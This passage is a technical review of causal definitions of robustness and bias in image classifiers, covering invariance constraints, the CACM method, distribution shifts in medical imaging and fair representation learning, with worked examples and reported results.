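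Published tests cover the environment, the sensor and processing unevenly. In the review, which covers work up to July 2021, 25 evaluations focused on the sensor (mostly on noise), nine on the environment and seven on processing. Another 13 combined all three. A team worried about snow and branches therefore had fewer published tests to draw on than a team worried about noise.

### "Rare" or "shifted" depends on the assumed distribution

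Whether a change counts as a corruption or a shift depends on the distribution the engineers assumed. With $\delta$ at 1%, a photograph of a sign in falling snow is neither rare nor shifted if snow appears in 10% of the images in the assumed distribution, say for cars in Norway. For cars in Egypt, the same photograph is a rare value. If the engineers assumed a distribution without any snow, it lies outside the support. The photograph and the model's output are the same in all three cases. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and regard the ability to state such assumptions as an advantage of the causal approach.

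Rarity also depends on whether we consider variables singly or together. If dusk appears in 10% of images, snow in 5% and an obstructing branch in 4%, none of them is rare at a threshold of 1%. If they are independent, all three occur in only 0.02% of images. Dim light and long exposures, by contrast, occur together far more often than they would if they were independent.

The assumed distribution of severities can affect which corruption looks worst. *RobustCLEVR* tested models that divide a picture into its separate objects, and scored the overlap between predicted and true objects from 0 to 1. When all severities were equally likely, one of the models, SPAIR, scored 0.25 under gamma distortion, which alters the brightness curve, and 0.40 under lens distortion. When most severities were mild and a few were extreme, it scored 0.31 under gamma distortion and 0.24 under lens distortion, so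 lens distortion was the worse of the two.

The choice also determines what a fair test is. The 2021 review recommends keeping corrupted images out of training so that they are new to the model in the final test. It found 18 studies that had trained on corruptions, and in ten of them the training corruptions appeared to match those in the test. But if it occasionally snows where people will use the model, leaving snow out of the training data is also artificial.

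*RobustCLEVR* trained each model twice, once on clean scenes only and once on a set in which each type of corruption made up 1% of the images. Including corrupted images in training lowered the scores of most models. This surprised the researchers, but the result is weak evidence.

One model, IODINE, fell from 0.63 to 0.27 on blurred images, but it also fell from 0.65 to 0.29 on clean ones, so the second version was worse on both. Another, SPACE, rose from 0.12 to 0.73 on clean images, presumably because its first training run had failed. With one run per condition, chance differences between runs could account for much of the result.

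A list of requirements should probably state the assumed places, seasons and cameras, and estimate how often each condition occurs. These details probably matter more than whether a condition is called a corruption or a shift.

### What an adversary may change

Zhang and colleagues decide which changes a model should withstand by asking what somebody could tamper with. Their graph contains the class $Y$, factors $M$ that can be manipulated, and other causes $Z$ that nobody can set in the application at hand. Only an intervention on $M$ counts as a valid manipulation. For a road sign, $M$ might include stickers and lamps, and $Z$ the fading of old paint. Swapping the sign for a different kind changes $Y$, so a classifier that reads the new sign correctly has not failed.

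The definition excludes some standard attacks. An algorithm that searches for small pixel changes to fool a classifier uses the class, and the altered image may no longer show the original class. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that such attacks are not guaranteed to be valid, however small the change. This is stricter than treating every attack as $do(X=x')$, which doesn't by itself ensure that the altered image still shows the same sign.

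Their main experiment, from 2020, is now mostly of historical interest. They shifted digits from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, sideways or up and down. An ordinary network trained on centred digits did badly on shifted ones. Adding digits shifted in one direction to the training data improved the network's performance on that direction but worsened it on the other. The 2021 review cites similar findings for noise and distortions, where training on some corruptions did not protect against others.

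Zhang and colleagues built a model called deep CAMA, which learns how $Y$, $M$ and $Z$ produce an image. To classify a picture, it estimates how well each possible class would explain it, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

When the test images contain an unfamiliar manipulation, the researchers retrain only the parts of the model that deal with $M$, using test images without labels. Before retraining, deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network on moved digits. Retraining on 1% of the moved images was enough to make it clearly better. Retraining on horizontal movement did not harm its performance on vertical movement.

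In a separate test on synthetic measurements, the researchers deliberately gave the model a wrong graph. Its accuracy fell, but it remained more robust than the ordinary network as long as the errors in the graph were not too severe. They designed the method for manipulations that do not depend on the class and grouped all manipulations into a single variable. Neither simplification would suit a dataset where, for example, stickers appear mostly on stop signs.

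### Same answer, same risk or same average

A requirement to "withstand darkness" can still mean three different things. The strictest concerns each individual image. Let $X(z)$ be the counterfactual image with the factor $Z$ set to $z$. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model $f$ counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for essentially every image,

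$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

One of their examples is a program that rates the sentiment of a sentence. Its rating shouldn't change when someone changes the gender of the sentence's subject.

Risk invariance concerns the expected loss, $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. Makar and colleagues call a model risk-invariant if this value is the same for every distribution in a stated family. Let $V$ be a nuisance factor and $X^*$ the part of the image that carries the label's information. Their family contains every distribution of the form

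$$P(X \mid X^*, V)\,P(X^* \mid Y)\,P(Y)\,P_t(V \mid Y)$$

Only the last term varies. Stop signs may appear in the dark more or less often than before, but their share of all signs and the optics stay the same. Kaur and colleagues apply the same definition to several nuisance factors at once.

The weakest demand concerns average performance. In their paper on audits, Drenkow and colleagues call a network robust to a factor $V$ when its average causal effect on a performance measure $M$ is close to zero:

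$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=\tilde v)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=v)] \approx 0$$

If $M$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the change in accuracy.

An average can hide a great deal. Suppose someone darkens 1,000 images, which makes 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers correct. The average effect is zero, although 200 images changed status. Say that the images show two kinds of sign and the results were as follows:

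| | Correct in normal light | Correct after darkening |
|---|---|---|
| 500 stop signs | 400 | 300 |
| 500 give-way signs | 400 | 500 |
| All 1,000 signs | 800 | 800 |

Accuracy is 80% in both columns. But if only the stop signs are in the dark, the model gets $300+400=700$ right, or 70%. If only the give-way signs are in the dark, it gets $400+500=900$ right, or 90%. Darkness has no average effect on the model's accuracy, but the model is still not risk-invariant.

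Suppose instead that each kind of sign accounts for 50 of the losses and 50 of the gains. Accuracy is then 80% for both kinds in either light, so it stays at 80% however darkness and sign class are related. The model is risk-invariant if the loss function just counts errors. Darkening still changes 200 answers, although the total numbers of "stop" and "give way" answers stay the same because there are only two possible answers. Veitch and colleagues note that, in general, requiring the same distribution of predictions under different interventions is a weaker condition than requiring the same prediction for each example.

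In the graph used by Makar and colleagues, counterfactual invariance implies risk invariance. Risk invariance implies a zero average effect on accuracy, again if the loss counts errors, because the family includes the case where every image is dark and the case where none is. A poor model can still pass all three tests, for example a classifier that labels every image "stop", so Makar and colleagues look for the model with the lowest risk among the risk-invariant ones.

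Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict a requirement. If the permitted range of darkness includes a completely black frame, every sign has a version that is the same black picture. A model that must give each sign the same answer as its black version must therefore give every sign the same answer. So before choosing a robustness requirement, we have to ask whether the changed image still contains enough information to identify the sign.

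Invariance can have a drawback even where the sign stays legible. Veitch and colleagues show that it can make a model discard information that would have been useful in every domain. If warnings of icy roads are more common in snow wherever the model is used, snow can help identify a half-hidden sign, but a model invariant to snow can't use that clue.

The demands also require different evidence. Checking counterfactual invariance directly requires at least two versions of the same scene, whereas ordinary photographs are sometimes enough to estimate an average effect. Both kinds of invariance imply statistical constraints that developers can impose during training. For the road-sign classifier, a workable requirement might be that lengthening the exposure within the camera's permitted range changes the answer for at most 1% of legible signs and lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point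 for any class of sign.

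## What the graph requires of the features a model learns

Before developers can train a model to "ignore the background", they need a statistical definition of ignoring it. Let $\phi(X)$ be the features that the model computes from an image $X$, let $A$ be the background and let $Y$ be the label. Existing training methods use two different definitions:

$$\phi(X) \perp A \qquad \text{or} \qquad \phi(X) \perp A \mid Y$$

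The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The outright constraint, on the left, requires the features to have the same distribution on every background. The within-label constraint, on the right, requires this only among images with the same label.

The two constraints can differ greatly, as they do in Waterbirds, a standard test for misleading backgrounds. The dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, a perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of those with land, which violates the outright constraint. Enforcing that constraint would push training away from the perfect classifier. Within each label, however, the classifier gives the same answer on both backgrounds,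 so it satisfies the within-label constraint.

In other datasets the within-label constraint is the wrong one. For example, two clinics might have similar patients, of whom a third have no shadow on the lung, a third have a small one and a third have a large one. The clinic with the old scanner labels every shadow as disease, while the clinic with the new scanner labels only large shadows as disease. A model that uses only shadow size ignores the scanner and satisfies the outright constraint. But among images labelled "disease", half the shadows from the old scanner are small and none from the new scanner are. The within-label constraint would therefore penalize the model for using the right feature.

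### Four ways an attribute can relate to the label

Kaur and colleagues work out which constraint is correct from the way the attribute came to be associated with the label. Their graph has five kinds of node:

- $X_c$, the hidden causal features, such as the shape of the bird
- $A$, the attributes, which are nuisance factors such as background or lighting
- $E$, the domain an image came from, such as a hospital
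- $Y$, the label
- $X$, the image

The arrows $X_c \to X$ and $A \to X$ mean that both the bird and the background affect the pixels. $X_c \to Y$ means that the causal features determine the label, and $E \to A$ means that attributes can vary between domains. Nobody observes $X_c$, so the model has to learn features $\phi(X)$ that can take its place. Kaur and colleagues require $\phi(X)$ to satisfy the same independences that $X_c$ satisfies in the graph.

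D-separation gives these independences. Every version of the graph contains the path $X_c \to X \leftarrow A$. The collider $X$ blocks this path because neither constraint conditions on the image. We still have to check whether another path connects $X_c$ to $A$.

If the attribute is independent of the label, no other path exists and both constraints hold. The hospital can be such an attribute in a collection of tissue slides for tumour detection, where staining differs between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the tumours.

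If the label causes the attribute, there is a path $X_c \to Y \to A$. In Waterbirds, for example, each background was chosen according to the kind of bird. The path is open, so $X_c$ and $A$ are associated, but conditioning on $Y$ blocks it, so only the within-label constraint holds.

If the label and the attribute share a cause $C$, the path is $X_c \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$. In the clinic example, $C$ is the clinic, which determines both the scanner and the labelling standard. $Y$ is a collider, so the path is blocked unless we condition on $Y$. The outright constraint is therefore correct, while the within-label constraint conditions on $Y$ and creates the problem with small shadows.

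Selection gives the path $X_c \to Y \to S \leftarrow A$, where $S$ is the decision to include an image, as when the picture editor kept photographs that were well lit or showed a rare animal. The dataset contains only the images that were selected, so using it means conditioning on the collider $S$, which opens the path. Conditioning on $Y$ blocks it again, so the within-label constraint is correct. For this case, Kaur and colleagues also require that either the causal features fully determine the label or whatever else affects the label is unrelated to the selection.

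| Relation of attribute to label | Path that matters | Constraint if the features cause the label | Constraint if the label causes the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Either | Either |
| Caused by the label | $X_c \to Y \to A$ | Within-label | Within-label |
| Confounded with the label | $X_c \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$ | Outright | Within-label |
| Linked by selection | $X_c \to Y \to S \leftarrow A$ | Within-label | Within-label |

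The domain $E$ may be associated with $X_c$, for example if one hospital sees more women than another. This association opens a path from $X_c$ through $E$ to $A$, and the constraints then hold only among images from the same domain. Conditioning on the domain is harmless in all four cases, so Kaur and colleagues recommend it whenever this association is possible.

### When the label causes the image

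The last column of the table reverses the arrow between $X_c$ and $Y$. This matters in the confounded case, where the path becomes $X_c \leftarrow Y \leftarrow C \to A$. $Y$ is no longer a collider, so conditioning on it blocks the path. Veitch and colleagues derived this difference for a single attribute in 2021, and Kaur and colleagues extended it to several attributes.

When a classifier predicts a dog's actual breed, the label causes the image, so the within-label constraint is correct for every attribute associated with the breed. A developer needs the outright constraint only when the label is based on the image's content, as an annotator's answer is, and the label and the attribute also share a cause.

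Veitch and colleagues tested the difference on text. They trained a language model to predict from a product review whether the product was in the category "Clothing". The review's sentiment was not supposed to affect the prediction. The category affects what people write, so the within-label constraint is correct. Enforcing it made the predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, whereas enforcing the outright constraint made them more sensitive than with no constraint.

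### Why the constraints are necessary but not sufficient

Kaur and colleagues consider all the distributions that a graph allows when $P(A \mid Y)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X_c)$ stays fixed. They prove that a predictor can have equal risk across these distributions only if it satisfies the same independences as $X_c$. The argument assumes that the image has only two sources, $X_c$ and $A$. A predictor that violates an independence satisfied by $X_c$ must therefore be using $A$, so its loss changes when the association between $A$ and the label does. For example, a classifier that uses only colour is wrong on 10% of images if colour agrees with the label in 90% of them, and on 90% if colour agrees in only 10%.

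So no fixed constraint suits every dataset, even when there is only one attribute. The outright constraint fails when the label causes the attribute or selection links them, and the within-label constraint fails in the confounded case of the main graph.

Many existing methods impose a fixed constraint on the features. Feature-matching methods make the distribution of features the same in every domain, $\phi(X) \perp E$, or the same within each label, $\phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$. Invariant risk minimisation instead requires the relation between the features and the label to be the same in every domain, $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$. Selection can break this constraint too, because it opens the path $Y \to S \leftarrow A \leftarrow E$.

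Satisfying the right constraint does not guarantee that a model is robust. Suppose the background is the only nuisance factor, and that it is recorded and caused by the label. If the predictions for each class have the same distribution on every background, then changing how often each class appears on each background cannot change the average loss. But if the images also contain a watermark that nobody recorded, a model can satisfy the constraint for the background and still rely on the watermark. Kaur and colleagues explain that the constraints are not sufficient because the causal features $X_c$ cannot be identified from the observed data. They give unrecorded attributes as an example of an influence that their training method, CACM, cannot remove.

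The constraints also describe distributions, so they reveal little about individual images. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independences limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if someone changed the nuisance factor. As with the darkened road signs, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a classifier answers "waterbird" for half of the scenes on water and half of those on land, swapping the background may change none of its answers or all of them.

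For models with discrete variables, Fawkes and Evans also show that a counterfactually invariant function can almost never use an input that the nuisance factor affects. If light affects every pixel, an exactly invariant classifier would almost always have to give every image the same answer. Approximate invariance is more realistic, and the constraints seem to help achieve it. When Veitch and colleagues altered common words in reviews so that they carried a misleading signal, the within-label constraint reduced the share of predictions that changed with the signal to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the outright constraint.

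### Testing the constraints on images

CACM, short for Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization, turns the table of constraints into a training method. The user states how each attribute relates to the label, or supplies a full graph, and the method adds a penalty for violating the corresponding constraint. For an attribute caused by the label, the penalty is

$$\sum_{e}\sum_{y}\sum_{a<a'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(\phi(X) \mid a, y, e),\; P(\phi(X) \mid a', y, e)\big)$$

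The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. For coloured digits, the formula compares the features of digits that share a domain and a label but differ in colour. Training minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, which the developer chooses.

In the digit experiment, colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. The researchers also made a quarter of the labels wrong at random, so a model that used only the digit's shape could get at most 75% right. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape did during training, but was usually wrong in the test. The researchers also rotated the digits by 15 and 60 degrees in the training domains and by 90 degrees in the test.

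The other experiments used Waterbirds and small NORB, a set of pictures of toys in five categories. In small NORB, lighting was associated with the category during training but not in the test, and the viewing angle also changed. The researchers also added a version of Waterbirds with darkness in half the training images and rain in all the test images. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

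| What changes in the test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Best of the 15 methods compared | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 39.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6% | 75.7% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
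| Toys: both | 64.0% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 61.2% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 37.7% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

CACM gained most where the label caused the attribute, as with colour and lighting. For rotation and viewing angle it did about as well as the best alternative, which makes sense because its constraint for an independent attribute is already used by several feature-matching methods. CACM scored 54.1% on colour and rotation together, higher than the other methods, but guessing would give about 50%.

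The existing method that matches features within labels scored only 29.4% on the colour problem, even though the within-label constraint is correct there. It compared images from different domains, whereas CACM compared images of different colours.

CACM therefore also had more information than the other methods, because only it received the colour of every training digit. The comparison on the original Waterbirds is fairer because every method received the backgrounds. CACM led by six points there. For the version with weather, Kaur and colleagues also tried giving the other methods both attributes. The best of them then reached 57.7%, less than the best of them had reached without the extra information.

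They also enforced different constraints for the toys' lighting, where the correct one conditions on both label and domain:

| Constraint on features and lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outright | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and domain | 85.4% |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that incorrect constraints hurt generalization. All of them gave lower accuracy than the correct constraint, but higher than the 65.5% from ordinary training. A wrong constraint seems to be dangerous when it is enforced too strongly. With a large $\lambda$, accuracy fell below 40% under the constraint that conditions only on the domain, while the correct constraint gave about the same accuracy at every $\lambda$ tested. Conditioning on the domain helped because the domains contained different toys. On the digits, where the domains had the same mix of shapes,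 it added only 0.7 points.

### Objections

A user has to know how each attribute relates to the label, and data often can't show this. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Kaur and colleagues also give tests that separate the other three relations, but these require that every attribute is recorded, all the associated attributes are of the same type, and the domain is unrelated to the causal features. Without these assumptions, someone has to specify the relation.

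Experts may disagree about the graph. Kaur and colleagues classify position as confounded with the label in a medical dataset where patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. But illness may cause both the position and the appearance of the lungs. If the label is a radiologist's reading of the scan, the graph contains the path $X_c \leftarrow \text{illness} \to A$. Conditioning on the label does not block this path, so neither constraint is correct. Veitch and colleagues describe this kind of common cause as the main limitation of their approach, because enforcing a constraint then discards more information than necessary. If the label is the illness itself, the within-label constraint is correct whether position is confounded with it or caused by it.

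The evidence from images is also narrow, because all the image experiments used attributes that were independent of the label or caused by it. Kaur and colleagues tested confounding and selection only on synthetic data with two numbers per example, where the constraint implied by the graph did perform better. They also chose the training settings using validation images from the test distribution, as earlier work on these datasets had done. A developer without images from where the model will be used might choose worse settings.

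Stronger models might also not need the constraints when the images are simple. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that ordinary training of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gives 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. CACM reached 84.5% with the older ResNet-50. The two experiments differ in other ways, but it is hard to show the value of a causal graph on a dataset where ordinary training does this well.

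Simple methods did better in a broader comparison. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on eight datasets, often with several shifts at once. On the three real-world datasets, a small network pre-trained on ImageNet averaged 61.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 57.9% with invariant risk minimisation and 70.3% with automatically chosen distortions of the training images.

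Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out equal risk in every case but does not rule out a general improvement. The finding suggests trying augmentation before building a penalty from a graph, although Jeon and colleagues did not test CACM.

Making models larger doesn't reliably remove the problem, however. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without further training. On one test, UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model about the type of car. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. When only model size varied, larger models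 scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although they did better in nearly half of the UrbanCars comparisons.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues did not test constraints derived from a graph, which would be hard to apply during the original training of such models. The largest training sets contain billions of web images, with few records of their backgrounds, lighting or nearby objects. A penalty like CACM's is probably more practical for fine-tuning a model on a smaller collection whose attributes the developers know.

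## Finding misleading associations in an existing dataset

Most developers work with images that somebody else collected. Before they can choose a constraint or a test, they have to find out how the nuisance factors in those images came to be associated with the labels. This takes three steps:

1. Draw how people chose, captured and labelled the images.
2. Trace every open path between each nuisance factor and the label.
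3. Decide whether each path will still exist where people use the model.

Suppose a developer has chest X-rays from two hospitals, A and B, which use different makes of scanner. At hospital A, 30% of the images have the label "pneumonia", compared with 10% at hospital B. The scanner doesn't cause pneumonia, but it affects how the image looks, so a classifier could learn to treat A's scanner as a sign of the disease. At least three paths could connect the scanner to the label:

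| Path | What happened | Will it persist in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner ← hospital → pneumonia → label | Hospital A has an emergency department, so its patients are sicker | Yes at A and B, but not necessarily elsewhere |
| Scanner ← hospital → labelling rule → label | Doctors at A label doubtful cases as pneumonia, and doctors at B don't | Not if the aim is to detect actual pneumonia |
| Scanner → image quality → kept ← pneumonia → label | A's scanner takes more poor images, and curators kept poor images only if they showed pneumonia | No, because users will submit every image |

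If the emergency department is the reason, a model used only in these two hospitals benefits from recognising the scanner. But a third hospital might have A's scanner and B's kind of patients, and the model would then report too much pneumonia.

The figures of 30% and 10% don't show which path is responsible, so the developer has to ask the hospitals. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, list what to ask about, including how patients came to be in the dataset, which devices the hospitals used, and how the annotators worked. The answers can change the graph. For example, if a label comes from the report of a radiologist who saw blood tests as well as the image, the graph needs an arrow from the blood tests to the label.

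### Five types of shift

Castro and colleagues also classify the differences between a training set and the setting where the model is used according to which mechanism changes. Here $B$ is the patient's actual anatomy, $X$ is the image, which measures the anatomy imperfectly, and $Y$ is the label.

| Shift | Where the label comes from | What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Someone reads the image | $P(B)$ | Older patients | Often none, if the training images cover the new patients |
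| Annotation | Someone reads the image | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A different grading scale | Recalibrate the labels or relabel |
| Prevalence | The label causes the image | $P(Y)$ | Fewer ill patients | Reweight the classes |
| Manifestation | The label causes the image | $P(B \mid Y)$ | The disease affects the anatomy differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | $P(X \mid B)$ | A new scanner | Standardise the images or adapt the features |

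Reweighting works for prevalence shift because $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose half the patients in the training set are ill, and the model gives an image an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4:1. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients are ill, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image are 1:9 instead of 1:1. The odds for this image therefore fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

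This correction assumes that nothing else has changed. To help determine which correction to apply, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a procedure that distinguishes between prevalence shifts, changes in the images themselves, and mixtures of the two. The paper tests the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

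Several shifts can also occur together. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on brain scans from a powerful research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then used on younger patients with ordinary hospital scanners. The change of scanner is an acquisition shift, and the change in patients' ages is a population shift. Annotation shift is harder to handle, and they see no clear solution unless someone knows how the labelling changed. A more recent survey, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), also describes changes in the predictive mechanism, such as new diagnostic criteria, as the most difficult kind of shift.

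Castro and colleagues treat selection separately, because it depends on the individual image or patient. If $S=1$ means that an image entered the dataset and the decision depended only on the image, then

$$P(Y \mid X, S=1) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Dermatologists, for example, biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. If they judge by the picture alone, a dataset of biopsied lesions preserves the relation between picture and diagnosis, but it contains few ordinary moles, so a model trained on it has to extrapolate to them. If selection depends only on the diagnosis, the result is a prevalence shift. If selection depends on both picture and diagnosis, as with the curators who kept poor-quality images only of pneumonia, it can create an association that did not exist among the patients.

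### What makes a dataset biased

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide the contents of an image into $X_Z$, the features caused by the patient's condition $Z$, and $X_A$, the features caused by the patient's group $A$. In a skin photograph, $X_Z$ might be the look of the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. The groups can also be patients scanned on different machines. A dataset is unbiased if

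$$Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z$$

so that, for a model that already knows what the lesion looks like, skin colour is no help in predicting the label. Three kinds of disparity between groups violate this definition.

In a prevalence disparity, the condition is more common in one group, so $P(Z \mid A)$ varies with $A$. Unequal access to dermatology clinics can cause this disparity. If patients in one racial group see a dermatologist only when a lesion is serious, the dataset will overstate how often lesions in that group are cancerous. The remedy is to collect more data or resample the existing images so the classes are balanced within each group.

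A presentation disparity means that the same condition looks different in different groups, so $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ varies. Jones and colleagues describe hospitals that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. A model can then learn to use traces of the local machine in a scan to decide how to interpret it. Jones and colleagues doubt that any algorithm can correct presentation disparities in general, so the remaining option is to collect better data.

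In an annotation disparity, patients with the same condition get different labels, so $P(Y \mid Z, A)$ varies. For instance, a language model might extract labels from radiologists' reports and make more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Relabeling the images with one consistent policy fixes this. Until then, test results are hard to interpret because the test labels have the same errors.

Each disparity can also be legitimate. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, breast cancer presents differently in men and women, and doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis. A model should normally use such information, and a developer might even supply the patient's age as an input.

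Jones and colleagues suggest separating legitimate paths from unfair ones by asking whether each path would remain in an unbiased setting. This differs slightly from asking whether the path will persist once the model is in use. Unequal access to clinics may well persist, but it isn't a good basis for a diagnosis, so they recommend involving a medical ethicist.

### Opposed explanations for the same data

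Suppose 100 men and 100 women in a dataset have a shadow on the lung, and doctors labelled all the women but only 50 of the men as ill. Perhaps men more often have harmless scars that look the same. A model should then take sex into account and give a man with a shadow a 50% probability of illness. Or perhaps the doctors missed half of the ill men, in which case the model should ignore sex and give everyone with a shadow a probability of 100%.

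Both explanations fit the images, labels and sexes in the dataset equally well, so further analysis of the same records could not show which is correct. Following up the 50 men labelled healthy could settle the question.

Jones and colleagues call this problem "no fair lunch". They argue that, for any dataset, someone could construct conflicting causal models that fit the data equally well but call for different corrections. Every method for reducing bias and every metric for measuring it therefore relies on an assumption about the causes. For example, a method that makes the model diagnose men and women equally often would be right if the doctors missed ill men, but wrong if the men had scars.

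They accept that a standard set of methods might work in a field where all datasets have similar graphs and obvious sources of bias. But they don't think medical imaging is such a field, because its machines, patients and diagnostic procedures vary too much.

### How well the image reveals the group

A model can treat two groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction as an average over groups:

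$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

The model can learn a separate rule for each group if it can infer the group $a$ from the image $x$, but it has to apply the same mixture of rules to everyone if the image contains no information about the group.

Whether a model can recognise a patient's group affects how much harm wrong labels do. Suppose that an image indicates a 60% probability of disease, and that annotators have labelled a quarter of the ill patients in Group 1 as healthy. A model that recognises Group 1 will learn a probability of 45% for its patients with such images and, with a threshold of 50%, classify them as healthy. If the groups are equally large and the model can't tell them apart, it will learn 52.5% for all patients with such images and classify them as ill.

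Jones and Glocker first measured how well a classifier could recognise a patient's group in 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. They used the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

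They then changed the labels of 25% of the ill patients in Group 1 to "healthy". For each combination, they trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall more for Group 1, while the other group was mostly unaffected. However, the other group also lost accuracy on the dataset with the AUC of 0.986, perhaps because learning separate rules left fewer training images for each one.

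These results fit the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 came from chest X-rays and all five below it came from skin or retinal images. The chest X-ray datasets are also much larger, which probably makes a small loss easier to detect. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of recognisable groups from other differences between the datasets.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on breast density in mammograms, with groups defined by hardware differences and 30% of labels changed in one direction. Group size had a separate effect. The researchers also warn that wrong labels in the validation set matter when a clinic uses that set to choose a diagnostic threshold.

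### When removing group information helps

Fair representation learning trains a model whose features contain no information about the group, to prevent the harm that recognising the group could cause. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can't achieve its aims when the training and test data have the same distribution.

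The proof uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $R_0$ be the features from ordinary training and $R$ the features after removal. Removal is effective if ordinary training would have encoded the group and the new features do not:

$$I_{\text{train}}(A; R_0) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R) = 0$$

It is harmless if the new features are as informative about the label as the whole image:

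$$I_{\text{test}}(Y; R) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X)$$

The researchers assume that an ordinarily trained model uses all the information that helps predict the label and nothing else. If the model encodes the group, then group features must help predict the label in the training data, even for a model that already has the disease features. If removing the group features doesn't worsen test predictions, they must not help in the test data. If both are true, the training and test distributions must differ. The assumption may fail for a model with too little training data. Removing group features could then help by preventing the model from learning accidental patterns.

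Jones and colleagues trained 660 models using the same 11 combinations. Their main method trains the model against a second network that predicts the group from the model's features. When they split each original dataset randomly into training and test images, this method never clearly beat ordinary training for either group.

They also trained models on deliberately biased data and tested them on the original data, which they treated as unbiased. They altered the data for half of the ill patients in Group 1 by blurring their images (a presentation disparity), dropping them from the dataset (a prevalence disparity) or labelling them healthy (an annotation disparity). Removing group information improved accuracy for Group 1 when the disparity was in presentation and the groups were easy to recognise. It helped little with the other two disparities. When the groups were hard to recognise, it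 substantially lowered accuracy for both groups.

This result conflicts with *No Fair Lunch*, in which Jones and colleagues suggested removing group information as a possible remedy for prevalence disparities and doubted that an algorithm could fix presentation disparities. The poor result on prevalence makes sense because removal enforces the previous section's outright constraint, which even a perfect classifier violates when a disease is more common in one group. Removal may have worked on presentation partly because the blur was artificial, which probably made it easier to separate from signs of disease than a real difference in how patients look.

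Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected biases are unlikely to match the complexity of real ones. Real examples are hard to find because a proper test needs an unbiased dataset, and anyone who had one could train on it instead.

### Why ImageNet looks unlike LAION

Web images rarely come with records as detailed as a hospital's, but researchers can still study how people selected them. ImageNet's creators searched the photo site Flickr for each category and hired people to check the results. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) investigates what the dataset would have looked like if its creators had selected images using only their captions.

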